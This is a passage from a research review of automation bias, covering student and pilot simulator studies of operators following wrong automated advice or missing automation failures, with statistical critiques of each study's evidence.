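The aid in W/PANES failed 12 times in little more than an hour, so students had many reminders that it could fail. The pattern of failures also matters, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had shown a few years earlier in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some of them, the routine's reliability stayed constant at a low or a high level, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

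After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. When people did the monitoring without the other two tasks, they detected failures very well regardless of the automation's reliability.

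People in the multi-task condition were therefore capable of noticing the failures, but they had too much else to do, and monitoring steady automation was the easiest task to neglect. If this carries over to aircraft, omission errors should be more common on a busy approach than in quiet cruise flight. However, boredom on a night crossing, which a 30-minute session can't reproduce, might cancel out the advantage of having little else to do.

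The automation in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas an airliner's warning systems may never fail during a pilot's entire time on the type. Researchers can approximate this by making an aid fail only once, after it has been right many times in a row. This reduces statistical power, because each participant can have only one first failure.

### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

A research group in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until something breaks, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor failing. The operator then has to identify the cause and order the right repair. A decision aid offers a diagnosis, which the operator can check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. These readings are hidden, and each click shows one of them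 for ten seconds, so the computer can record which ones people opened before they accepted a diagnosis. Researchers could not learn this from button presses in W/PANES.

In two experiments by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues, published in 2008, 21 per cent of participants in one and 75 per cent in the other followed a wrong automated diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. These results fit the explanation that people follow wrong automated advice because they fail to check it.

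Later results from the same simulation were less favourable to it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students for a day, gave them a test, which all of them passed, and brought them back for the experiment. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout, and the others used one of three versions of the aid. The simplest only displayed a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed. Students with an aid were told that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

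The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over nearly two hours, then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Studies of commission errors usually lack such a baseline, but here the students who worked by hand also had to name a cause and could get it wrong. The fault was not especially difficult, so the wrong advice must account for most of the errors.

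As in W/PANES, the aid helped when it worked. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100 per cent of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without, and they were faster. When the diagnosis was wrong, 43 per cent of students followed it with the simplest version, 50 per cent with the second and 36 per cent with the most automated one. With groups of 14, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for or against the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps in routine work but does more harm when it fails.

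In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of these 44 (5 per cent) followed the critical wrong diagnosis later on. For the other 44, the critical diagnosis was the first wrong one they had met, and nine (20 per cent) followed it. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more over the rest of the session, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Their trust ratings slowly recovered as the aid went on being right, but they kept checking.

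A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. After five correct diagnoses, six out of 22 students followed the aid's first wrong one, and after 20, three out of 22 did. Manzey and colleagues had expected the opposite, but the numbers are too small to show that more experience with a reliable aid helps.

These percentages are rough. With nine errors among 44 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 34 per cent. The rate at first failure varies much more widely across the group's experiments, even though they all used essentially the same simulation and similar participants. Since the rate varies this much within one laboratory, there is little reason to expect any particular value in a cockpit.

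### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Those readings unambiguously contradicted the aid.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent noticeably more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who accepted it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who accepted it had looked at the readings without taking them in, and compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

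The second experiment tested this idea more directly. As soon as students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and they answered a questionnaire about what they had checked and what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings.

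Across both experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones, 13 of them without checking it fully. Failure to check therefore explains fewer than half of the errors if "checking" means opening the information. It explains nearly all of them if checking means taking the information in, but the explanation is then much less useful in practice. Requiring people to consult a second source, one of the remedies Skitka had hoped for, would probably not have helped the 16 students who had already opened every reading. Requiring people to read a value aloud or type it in might work better, because they would have to process the number, but neither experiment tested this.

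The second experiment also gives little support to the discounting account, since only one of the 11 students demonstrably knew about the conflict and overrode it. This agrees with the null results of the scenario studies. The philosophers' distinction between weak and strong automation bias does not obviously cover someone who opens a reading and then believes it was normal.

The evidence for looking without seeing is still weak because it depends heavily on four people. A click shows that a reading was on the screen, but not that anyone looked at it. The questionnaire also came after the decision, and people tend to remember information in a way that fits their decision. A student might have noticed the low nitrogen flow, dismissed it as a minor oddity and then remembered it as normal, which would be discounting rather than looking without seeing. The viewing times are evidence against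 this, because someone who noticed a conflict and reasoned it away should have needed longer than usual. Recording eye movements and asking for the readings before the decision would help to separate these possibilities, although asking would also make people pay more attention.

Pilots could be more vulnerable to this error than students because they have performed the same checks hundreds of times and almost always found what they expected. But their experience may also help them recognise an abnormal reading at a glance. A study that records only whether pilots looked at a gauge would not show whether they are more or less vulnerable than students.

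### When is it worth checking?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray raised a more basic objection to this research. People watching several displays will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one changes, even if they divide their attention as well as possible. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To establish that participants were complacent, researchers have to work out how often a sensible person would check and show that they checked less often. The sensible rate may be very low if failures are rare and checking takes a lot of effort.

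Manzey and colleagues applied this idea by determining, for each fault, the smallest set of readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, and comparing it with the readings people opened. In the first experiment, students opened 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. Someone who only counted clicks would have mistaken this for growing complacency, but the students were mostly becoming more efficient. They did skimp when checking was laborious. The most complex faults required them to intervene in the system to distinguish between two possible causes, and students with the most automated aid often skipped this step.

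Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) applies a similar standard to flight simulation. The model rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention between tasks and identifies the most efficient one. In earlier experimental data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient with time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

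A simple rule captures the main idea. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, L the loss from following it when it is wrong, and c the cost of checking, which includes the attention taken from other tasks and the delay if the message turns out to be right. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth making when

p × L > c

or, put differently, when the loss is more than 1/p times the cost of checking.

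In W/PANES, about 6 per cent of the aid's instructions were wrong, so checking was worthwhile if following a wrong instruction was more than 17 times as bad as glancing at a gauge (1/0.06 ≈ 17). If a computer recommends a routine setting on every flight and is wrong once in 100,000 times, checking is worthwhile only if an error is more than 100,000 times as bad as the effort of checking. If a check costs the equivalent of $1 and a wrong setting wastes $1,000 of fuel, the expected saving from a check is one cent, and a pilot who accepts the setting without looking is behaving sensibly. With an error rate of 6 per cent, the expected saving would be $60, and the same behaviour would be careless. If the wrong setting could cause $1 million of damage, checking would be worthwhile even at one error in 100,000, because the expected saving would be $10.

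The W/PANES students checked the aid too rarely, unless they cared very little about the result, which is possible for students earning course credit. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the experiment didn't define how bad an error was compared with a glance. But the unaided students had to watch the gauges and the map all the time, and they didn't steer significantly differently from the aided students or find the session harder. This suggests that checking was not much of a burden. The aided students also believed that the aid was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, so by their own estimate, an error only had to be between five and six times as bad as a glance for checking to be worthwhile.

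The rule explains some of Parasuraman and colleagues' findings. When monitoring was the only task, checking the automated system didn't take attention away from other tasks, so c was close to zero and people detected failures very well. The rule is less successful at explaining the findings on constant reliability. Automation whose reliability is constantly low gives people a strong reason to keep checking, yet people detected failures poorly under constant reliability in general. People may respond more to changes in an aid's performance than to its average performance.

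The rule needs amending if people can look at information without taking it in. If a check reveals an existing error only half of the time, its expected benefit is halved, and at some point a sensible person would stop checking. Inattentive checking is therefore a poor compromise, because it takes nearly as much effort as proper checking and achieves much less.

It is also easy to use the wrong value for p. Suppose a fire warning sounds falsely on one flight in 100,000, and that real engine fires are equally rare and always trigger it. The system almost never errs, but half of its fire warnings are false. A pilot who hears one should therefore use a p of 50 per cent, not 0.001 per cent, and has good reason to check the other instruments if there is time. While the warning is silent, the chance of an unannounced fire at any given moment is minute, and frequent checks for one would waste attention.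 Moray's argument can therefore excuse many omission errors with a highly reliable system, but few commission errors.

### From frequent errors to rare ones

Laboratory aids have to fail often enough for researchers to observe the consequences within a few hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on an aid normally develops over months and years, and that they can't tell how this affects the strength of their results.

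People may be more likely to follow a wrong message when errors are rare. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, an early failure cut the later error rate from 20 to 5 per cent, and a pilot whose warning system has never been wrong has not had that experience. All the students in these experiments had also just been told that their aid could fail, while a pilot may have been told years ago. The 20 per cent error rate at first failure could therefore be an underestimate for the cockpit, and the six failures of each type in W/PANES may have kept those students unusually alert. However, errors did not increase when the number of correct diagnoses rose from five to 20, so nobody can simply extrapolate from hours of use to years.

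Higher stakes should have the opposite effect. Shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than pressing the wrong button in a student experiment, so L is larger and careful checking is worthwhile even when p is small. Pilots also know their instruments well, so they can check faster. But c may be higher too, because a real fire burns longer while the crew confirms it. Pilots could therefore make more commission errors than students, or far fewer.

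The share of wrong messages that people follow also doesn't show how many accidents result, because that depends on how often the aid is wrong. In W/PANES, about 6 per cent of instructions were wrong and students followed 65 per cent of those, so there were nearly four harmful responses per 100 instructions. If an aid gave one wrong instruction in 100,000 and pilots followed every wrong one, the rate of harmful responses would be about 3,900 times lower. The pilots would still look worse than the students in an experiment that measured only responses to wrong messages.

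## Pilots in flight simulators

Aviation Today treated the W/PANES results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, although the experiment's participants were students. NASA had already spent years studying professional pilots, and Skitka modelled the aeroplane scenario on an emergency from one of NASA's first simulations. Reviews of automation bias often report only that 75 per cent of crews with an automated checklist in that simulation followed its wrong advice to shut down an engine, against 25 per cent of crews with a paper checklist.

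### A bird strike after take-off

Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani designed the simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center to find out whether electronic checklists reduce errors. Mosier then used the recordings, made in the winter of 1990, to study how the crews made decisions. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) also uses them, to study what pilots learn from watching each other, and describes the set-up in detail.

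Twenty-four pilots from one large US airline formed 12 crews. After a day of training, they flew four short legs, starting in San Francisco, in NASA's Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator. The simulator represented a twin-engine airliner for about 200 passengers, with five touch screens in the cockpit. Air traffic controllers talked to the crews in real time and also played the pilots of other aircraft, using a device that disguised their voices. A simulator operator acted as mechanic, dispatcher and flight attendant, and delivered paperwork to the cockpit in person.

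The experimenters ran a full-mission simulation in a simulator that could move, but they left the motion off. Skitka calls this "full-flight simulation", although it was not a full-flight simulator session in the regulatory sense.

The experimenters randomly assigned each crew one of three checklists. With the paper version, a pilot read the items from a card or booklet. With the manual electronic version, the pilot touched each item on the screen and the computer checked whether the crew had completed it. The automatic version checked about 70 per cent of the items by itself and showed the completed ones in green, so the pilot only had to deal with the rest.

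The emergency came on the last leg. Before departure, the crew heard about birds near the end of the runway. Shortly after take-off, an engine fire warning sounded and its light came on for nine seconds. The crew of another aircraft reported a bird strike over the radio. The fire warning then stopped, and no other instrument indicated a fire, but both engines had lost performance. The right engine was much worse and produced very little thrust.

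### One crew in four against three in four

In one passage, Segal defines the crews' error as shutting down the left engine, since the real problem was with the right one. In another, the error is shutting down either engine, and leaving both running counts as good performance. By either definition, six of the 12 crews made the error: one of the four with the paper checklist, two of the four with the manual electronic checklist, and three of the four with the automatic one. All 12 crews landed safely.

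The 75 and 25 per cent in the reviews are therefore three of four crews and one of four. If four of the eight crews would have shut down an engine with either checklist, random assignment would put at least three of them in the automatic group 24 per cent of the time (17 of 70 possible splits). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent for the automatic checklist and from 1 to 81 per cent for paper. One of the three crews that shut down an engine with the automatic checklist restarted it immediately. Without that crew, the difference is two crews against one.

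It is also unclear whether the crews followed advice from the checklist. In Segal's account, all three versions of a procedure had the same number of action items but differed in how the crew worked through them. All the crews saw the same fire warning. On this description, the experiment compared ways of completing a checklist after a misleading warning, not crews with and without an automated adviser.

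Mosier and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in 1992 than the reviews suggest. They also compared crews who performed steps from memory with crews who used the checklist, and concluded that both memorised steps and automated checklists discourage crews from gathering information. If so, routine is part of the problem, and a pilot with no computer could make the same mistake by running through a memorised drill. Degani and Palmer also warned, in their 1991 paper on the simulation, that a checklist that monitors everything the crew does might have a drawback.

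The crews' conversations offer some support for the failure-to-check account. Mosier found that crews discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automated, and that crews who left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. However, Segal found no difference between the groups in total talk. Crews who shut down an engine did 58 per cent of their talking during the emergency, compared with 45 per cent for the others, but Segal could not tell whether the extra talk led to the shutdown or followed from it. Pilots can also read a gauge without mentioning it, and nobody recorded which gauges they looked at.

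An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit and rated the crews reached a different conclusion from Mosier's. The pilot rated the automatic group highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with about 3.9 for each of the other groups. For the emergency itself, the automatic group had no significant advantage over the paper group. Two former captains who rated the videos gave nearly everybody a 3, and Segal discarded their ratings as useless.

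The observer could see which checklist each crew had, and the rating scales covered teamwork and workload more than the choice of engine. A crew can communicate well and still shut down the wrong engine, so the good ratings don't refute Mosier's finding. But they make it harder to claim that the automatic checklist made crews worse in general. Crews with the automatic checklist also completed the checklist after engine start significantly faster than the others.

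Some later checklist experiments have been no larger. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 commercial pilots to compare a new automated checklist with a reproduction of the one in the Boeing 787.

### The same emergency on paper

Skitka's aeroplane scenario and the bird strike simulation are the closest to a matched pair in this literature. The scenario kept the simulation's central conflict, in which an alarm draws attention to one engine while the other is in worse condition, but changed much else.

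| | Simulator | Written scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Two airline pilots together | One student |
| Possible responses | Shut down either engine, or leave both running | Turn off engine 1 or engine 2 |
| Alarm | Fire warning that stopped after nine seconds | Flashing message with a recommendation |
| Engine gauges | Both engines impaired, the right one more | Engine 1 normal, engine 2 failing |
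| Reliability of the sources | Left to the crew's judgement | Given as percentages in every question |
| Number of decisions | One emergency | 18 versions of one emergency |
| Other work | Flying, radio calls, checklists | None |
| What the researchers varied | Type of checklist | Reliability and distance to the airport |

Half of the crews shut down an engine, and students followed the computer in 50.5 per cent of their choices, but the similarity is a coincidence. Skitka's design gave the computer and the gauges the same set of reliabilities, so students who always followed the more reliable source and split ties evenly would follow the computer in exactly 50 per cent of their choices. That figure would have been different if the computer had been more reliable in most questions. The crews' figure depends on one event and on how many crews had each checklist.

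The effects of the experimental variables can't be compared either. The simulation varied the checklist, which has no counterpart in the scenario, and only the scenario varied reliability. The two studies therefore can't show whether an effect has even the same direction in both settings.

The change in possible responses matters most. Six crews in the simulator left both engines running, which was the right answer by the stricter of Segal's two definitions. Skitka removed that option for the students to keep action bias out of the result. This makes the scenario a cleaner test of trust in computers, but a less faithful copy of the original emergency. A crew that shut down an engine in the simulator may have trusted the warning, or may have felt that a fire warning and a loss of power demanded some response.

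The simulation also came first, and the written scenario simplified an event from it, so the simulator study was not a later test of the scenario finding. For the two studies to test whether findings transfer from scenarios to simulators, researchers would have to give pilots the written version or put the students' exact choice into a simulator.

### A false engine fire in a part-task simulator

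A 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias directly. Twenty-five pilots of airliners with electronic displays each flew a part-task simulator alone. At several points the automation failed without an alert, for example by not changing altitude correctly, and the pilots could notice this only by checking the displays. They missed 55 per cent of these failures.

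The simulator also produced a false engine fire message while the other engine indications remained normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. When asked later, the pilots said a warning message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire.

This answer makes the result more troubling than the one in W/PANES, where students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions, because it shows that the pilots fell short of a standard they themselves endorsed. Without it, an outsider might defend the shutdown as reasonable caution, since an engine fire can destroy an aircraft and nobody had told the pilots that their gauges were always right. The displays were also of a kind the pilots used at work, so unfamiliarity with the equipment can't fully explain the result.

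The pilots gave this answer after the flight, however, when nobody was in a hurry and the question may have suggested that the fire was false. A pilot might sincerely believe that a message is not enough evidence, and still judge in the air that waiting for more is too risky. Airlines also train pilots to respond to fire warnings with a fixed procedure. The experiment can't separate the effect of the computer from that of the training, because no group received the same false alarm from a gauge or a colleague.

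The missed events also lack a comparison because this experiment, unlike the W/PANES experiment, had no group that worked without the automation. A pilot who sets an altitude by hand can still set it wrongly and fail to notice, so pilots would have missed some unknown share of the 55 per cent anyway.

### What a rate of 100 per cent establishes

When everybody in a small sample makes an error, the true rate may still be below 100 per cent. Suppose each pilot has the same chance p of shutting down the engine, and that they decide independently. The chance that all n pilots do so is then pⁿ. The lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of p at which this outcome would have had a chance of only 2.5 per cent:

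pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For 25 pilots, this gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/25) ≈ 0.86. If fewer than 86 per cent of such pilots would shut down the engine, the chance of all 25 in a sample doing so would be less than 2.5 per cent. The limit would be 40 per cent with four pilots and 96 per cent with 100.

The sample for the fire may have been slightly smaller than 25. The 1998 paper reports that 67 per cent of pilots remembered cues that had been absent, and no whole number of pilots out of 25 gives that percentage (16 is 64 per cent and 17 is 68 per cent). Fourteen out of 21 would fit, as would 16 out of 24. The smaller sample would make little difference, because even with 21 pilots the lower limit for the shutdown is 84 per cent.

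The limit accounts only for chance in which pilots were sampled. All 25 pilots faced the same false engine-fire warning in the same simulator, so the result is good evidence about that warning but limited evidence about warnings in general. A different warning might have produced a very different rate. Many of the messages an airliner's computer issues are less urgent than an engine fire, and pilots may check those more carefully.

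The comparison with students is weaker than the percentages suggest because the two groups did different tasks. The students followed wrong instructions to press buttons, while the pilots responded to a fire. Chance among the participants does not explain the gap, since the pilots' lower limit of 86 per cent is well above the students' 65 per cent. The result still shows that professional pilots make commission errors, and that experience does not always prevent them.

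### Remembering cues that were absent

After the flight, 67 per cent of the pilots remembered at least one other fire indication that had not been present. If this was 14 of 21 pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 43 to 85 per cent. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it also occurred in the later experiment with two-pilot crews. The pilots cited these remembered indications to justify the shutdown.

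Mosier attributes the false memories to pilots' experience. In the past, fire messages have come with other signs of fire, so a pilot who sees the message expects those signs and may perceive them even when they are absent. The AutoCAMS students who opened an abnormal reading and remembered it as normal made a similar error.

But what pilots report remembering after the shutdown can't show what they perceived before it. As with the AutoCAMS questionnaire, the false reports could result from looking without seeing or from discounting. They could also result from failure to check, if pilots who never looked at the gauges later filled the gap in their memory with details of a typical fire from training.

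It is also unclear whether the pilots without false memories checked for other evidence. They may have known that the message was unsupported and acted on it anyway, or they may not have looked and then honestly reported that they remembered nothing else.

Because of these false memories, a pilot's account of why they shut down an engine is poor evidence for researchers of what the instruments displayed, even when the pilot gives it only minutes later and has no reason to lie.

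### Why conflicting displays are hard to notice

Mosier uses a distinction by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond to explain why pilots are vulnerable to automation bias. A pilot who judges the distance to a runway by eye combines several fallible cues, and the judgement is good if it matches the actual distance, which Hammond calls correspondence. A pilot who works from electronic displays mostly has to check whether they agree with each other and with the situation. Hammond calls this agreement coherence, and it is missing when, for example, a fire message appears next to normal engine readings.

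Experienced pilots can often judge distances intuitively because they have seen many runways. Mosier argues that intuition works badly for checking coherence, since the meaning of a number on a display can depend on the computer's mode. To find an inconsistency, the pilot must read the values and reason through them step by step. Yet designers favour pictures and colours, which encourage a quick impression, and often leave out or bury data they consider unnecessary.

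If this is right, pilots in a modern cockpit may find checking the automation harder than the W/PANES students did. The students' gauges were always on the screen, and a pointer in the red always meant the same thing. A pilot may have to call up another page to find the relevant value and then know what it should be in that phase of flight.

Mosier also summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information, some of it contradictory. When the information conflicted, they took longer, looked at more of it and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, their search was significantly less thorough, they tended to miss relevant information, and their diagnoses were less accurate. These effects were worse when the information conflicted.

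Pilots who had time investigated conflicting information, which is evidence against a general habit of dismissing whatever contradicts the first message. The results better fit the explanation that pilots fail to check, partly because of time pressure, which a fire warning also creates. But pilots probably check more in an experiment where diagnosis is their main job than in a flight where the message interrupts other work.

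### Accountability and a difference between students and pilots

Accountability is one of the few remedies that the research programme tried with both students and professionals. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 pilot experiment, making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect.

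Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Since every pilot shut down the engine, the difference in errors must have come from the unannounced failures.

Mosier sees the link between feeling accountable and catching failures as a sign that accountability encourages more analytical checking. But the researchers found this link only after the planned comparison had failed, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Pilots who realised they had caught the failures may also have described their attitude more favourably.

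With 25 pilots divided between conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of accountability as large as the one in students. Professional pilots may also have already felt a strong sense of responsibility, which left less room for the instructions to add to it. The results therefore don't establish that accountability fails to work on pilots, but they are a reason not to assume that a remedy that works on students will work on pilots too.

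### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airline pilots normally fly with another pilot, so the 1998 rates might overstate a full crew's errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied two-pilot crews in a follow-up, *Air crews and automation bias* (2001). Skitka reports that the crews flew in the mini-ACFS, a part-task simulator at NASA, and that automation bias remained a problem.

The experiment had no group of pilots flying alone under the same conditions, so it can't show whether a second trained pilot reduces the errors, only that one does not eliminate them. The research programme relied for that comparison on Skitka's W/PANES experiment with students, which found no significant benefit from a second person.

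Segal's videos from the bird strike simulation give some idea of how trained pilots monitor each other. In each crew, one pilot flew and the other handled the checklist. Pilots spent an average of 2.4 per cent of the flight looking across at the other's checklist display. With the manual electronic checklist, 60 per cent of the flying pilot's looks occurred while the other pilot was operating the display. The figure was 72 per cent with the automatic electronic checklist and 12.5 per cent with paper.

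The flying pilots were apparently following what their colleagues did, which should help them catch a wrong entry but not necessarily a wrong fire warning, because two people can check each other's actions carefully while both accept the message that prompted them. A second pilot independently checks the warning only by looking at something else, such as the engine gauges. Segal did not count looks at other instruments, so the videos don't establish how often pilots did this.

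### Advice about ice

The strongest evidence that automated advice can make pilots perform worse comes from experiments on icing, because one of them included pilots without an aid. Ice on the wing or the tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. A pilot usually lowers the nose after a wing stall but may have to pull back on the controls after a tail stall, so a wrong diagnosis can lead the pilot to do the opposite of what is needed.

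In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 per cent of cases. Those with an aid stalled in 18 per cent of cases when its information was accurate and in 89 per cent when it was inaccurate.

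With these figures one can estimate how accurate the aid has to be. If a is the share of cases in which it is right, the expected stall rate is

18a + 89(1 − a) per cent

The rate is below 30 per cent only if a, the proportion of the time the aid is right, is greater than about 0.83, which is close to the break-even point in W/PANES. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time would bring the rate down to about 22 per cent, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time would raise it to 36 per cent. The estimate assumes that pilots would respond to wrong advice in the same way whatever the aid's record, which is doubtful because pilots who had often seen it fail would probably follow it less.

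The comparison with the unaided group rules out the possibility that pilots simply handle icing badly, but it doesn't prove that they were biased, meaning that they relied on the aid more than they should have. Sarter and Schroeder chose icing because pilots have to decide about it quickly and under uncertainty, and following an aid is sensible if it is usually right and the other evidence is hard to interpret. A pilot has a much better reason to reject a message when an engine gauge plainly reads normal. Wrong advice also harmed performance more when the type of icing was unfamiliar, which suggests that pilots rely on an aid most when they have little knowledge of their own to check it against.

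Inaccurate advice was especially harmful with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays for aids that are not perfectly reliable. A status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, which may prompt the pilot to consider whether the diagnosis makes sense.

McGuirl and Sarter did not find the same difference between status and command displays in a later experiment, published in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with motion. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw continually updated information about the system's confidence. The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

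Sarter and Schroeder's groups had nine pilots each, so a few unusual individuals could have created or enlarged the original difference between displays, even though each pilot flew many approaches. That difference did not replicate, which is a reason to be cautious about recommending status displays as a remedy. The finding about confidence is easier to explain. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time cannot tell which fifth of its advice to reject, but current confidence information helps identify it. This information also distinguishes the result from the scenario studies, where students received different reliability figures but had nothing else to judge the advice by.

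### Monitoring in a Boeing 747-400 simulator

Two well-known studies used a simulator of an aircraft that airlines flew. Both are relevant to omission errors, but neither tested whether pilots follow wrong advice.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the first of these studies in 2007. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The scenario included difficult events involving the automation, such as mode changes. The autopilot's mode determines what the aircraft will do, such as hold its altitude or descend, and a small text display shows which mode is active.

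The pilots monitored basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the modes. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. Some looked at the mode display but did not understand what it implied for the aircraft. These results from professionals support the idea that people can look at information without checking it. The study tracked eye movements, which give better evidence than the clicks in AutoCAMS.

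Missing a mode change is close to an omission error, but Sarter and colleagues measured how well pilots monitored and understood the automation, not their reliance on a decision aid. The automation displayed the change, whereas the aids in the NASA studies gave no alert. They also found that poor displays and gaps in pilots' knowledge, neither of which is a bias, contributed to the failures.

*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) examined how pilots fly when automation is no longer available. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and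 recognising instrument failures. Modern crew alerting systems help with the latter by identifying many kinds of failure and recommending what to do about them.

This is a study of skill, but it affects how to interpret the 55 per cent of failures that pilots missed in 1998. If pilots also overlook instrument failures with less automation, a high miss rate does not by itself show that they were relying on an aid. The unaided students in W/PANES missed very few events, but their results may not predict what pilots would miss in a complex cockpit. However, the pilots in the skill study had spent years with automated alerts. Their difficulties without alerts may themselves be a long-term effect of automation, which an afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce.

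### AI advice on where to divert

More recent work examines advice on less urgent, more open decisions. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues studied 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert when they could not continue to their destination. This decision often has no single right answer, because pilots have to weigh weather, runway, fuel and what the passengers will need on the ground.

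The study compared an AI system that recommended airports with one that supported pilots throughout the flight, so they could form their own view of the options before they needed it. Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards from the situation and consider factors the system had no data on. Pilots decided faster when continuous support was combined with recommendations, although recommendations could disrupt their own reasoning.

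These findings concern how pilots reach a decision, so they don't provide a rate of commission errors to compare with the false engine fire. They do suggest a remedy that the older studies did not try, which is to have pilots assess the situation before they see a recommendation, so that they can more easily notice if it doesn't fit. Mosier and Skitka mostly looked for ways to make people check a message after it appeared. Assessing the situation first would be harder with a fire warning, which comes without notice and requires a response within seconds or minutes.

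### Action bias in the simulator

None of these experiments, in full-flight or simpler simulators, tested action bias. A test would have to vary whether the computer or the gauges indicated a need to act, as Skitka did in the car and nuclear scenarios. Neither the 1998 experiment nor the bird strike simulation did this. In the icing experiments, pilots had to act in any case, so the comparison between status and command displays concerns how explicit the advice was, not whether it recommended action.

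This evidence therefore does not answer Skitka's question about pilots. The experiments also differ so much in equipment, comparison group and measure that averaging their error rates would be meaningless.

| Experiment | Fidelity | Sample | Comparison group | Error measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strike, 1992 | Full mission, motion off | 12 two-pilot crews | Paper checklist | Shutting down an engine | Paper 1 of 4, manual 2 of 4, automatic 3 of 4 |
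| False engine fire, 1998 | Part-task | 25 single pilots | No unaided pilots | Missed failures; shutdown after a false warning | 55%; 100% |
| Two-pilot crews, 2001 | Part-task | Professional crews | No single pilots | Omission and commission errors | Errors persisted |
| Icing, 2001 | Simulated approaches | 27 pilots | 9 unaided pilots | Stalls | Unaided 30%, accurate advice 18%, inaccurate advice 89% |
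| Icing, 2006 | Approaches with motion | 30 instructor pilots | 15 without updated confidence | Stalls | Fewer with updated confidence |
| Mode monitoring, 2007 | Boeing 747-400, full mission | 20 pilots | None without automation | Unverified or unnoticed modes | Frequent |
| Manual skills, 2014 | Boeing 747-400 | 16 pilots | Same pilots at other automation levels | Lapses in flying and navigation | Mental tasks worse than manual control |
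| Diversions, 2024 | Realistic decision task | 32 pilots | Other forms of AI support | Decision process and speed | No commission error rate |

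## The dispute over nuclear control room simulators

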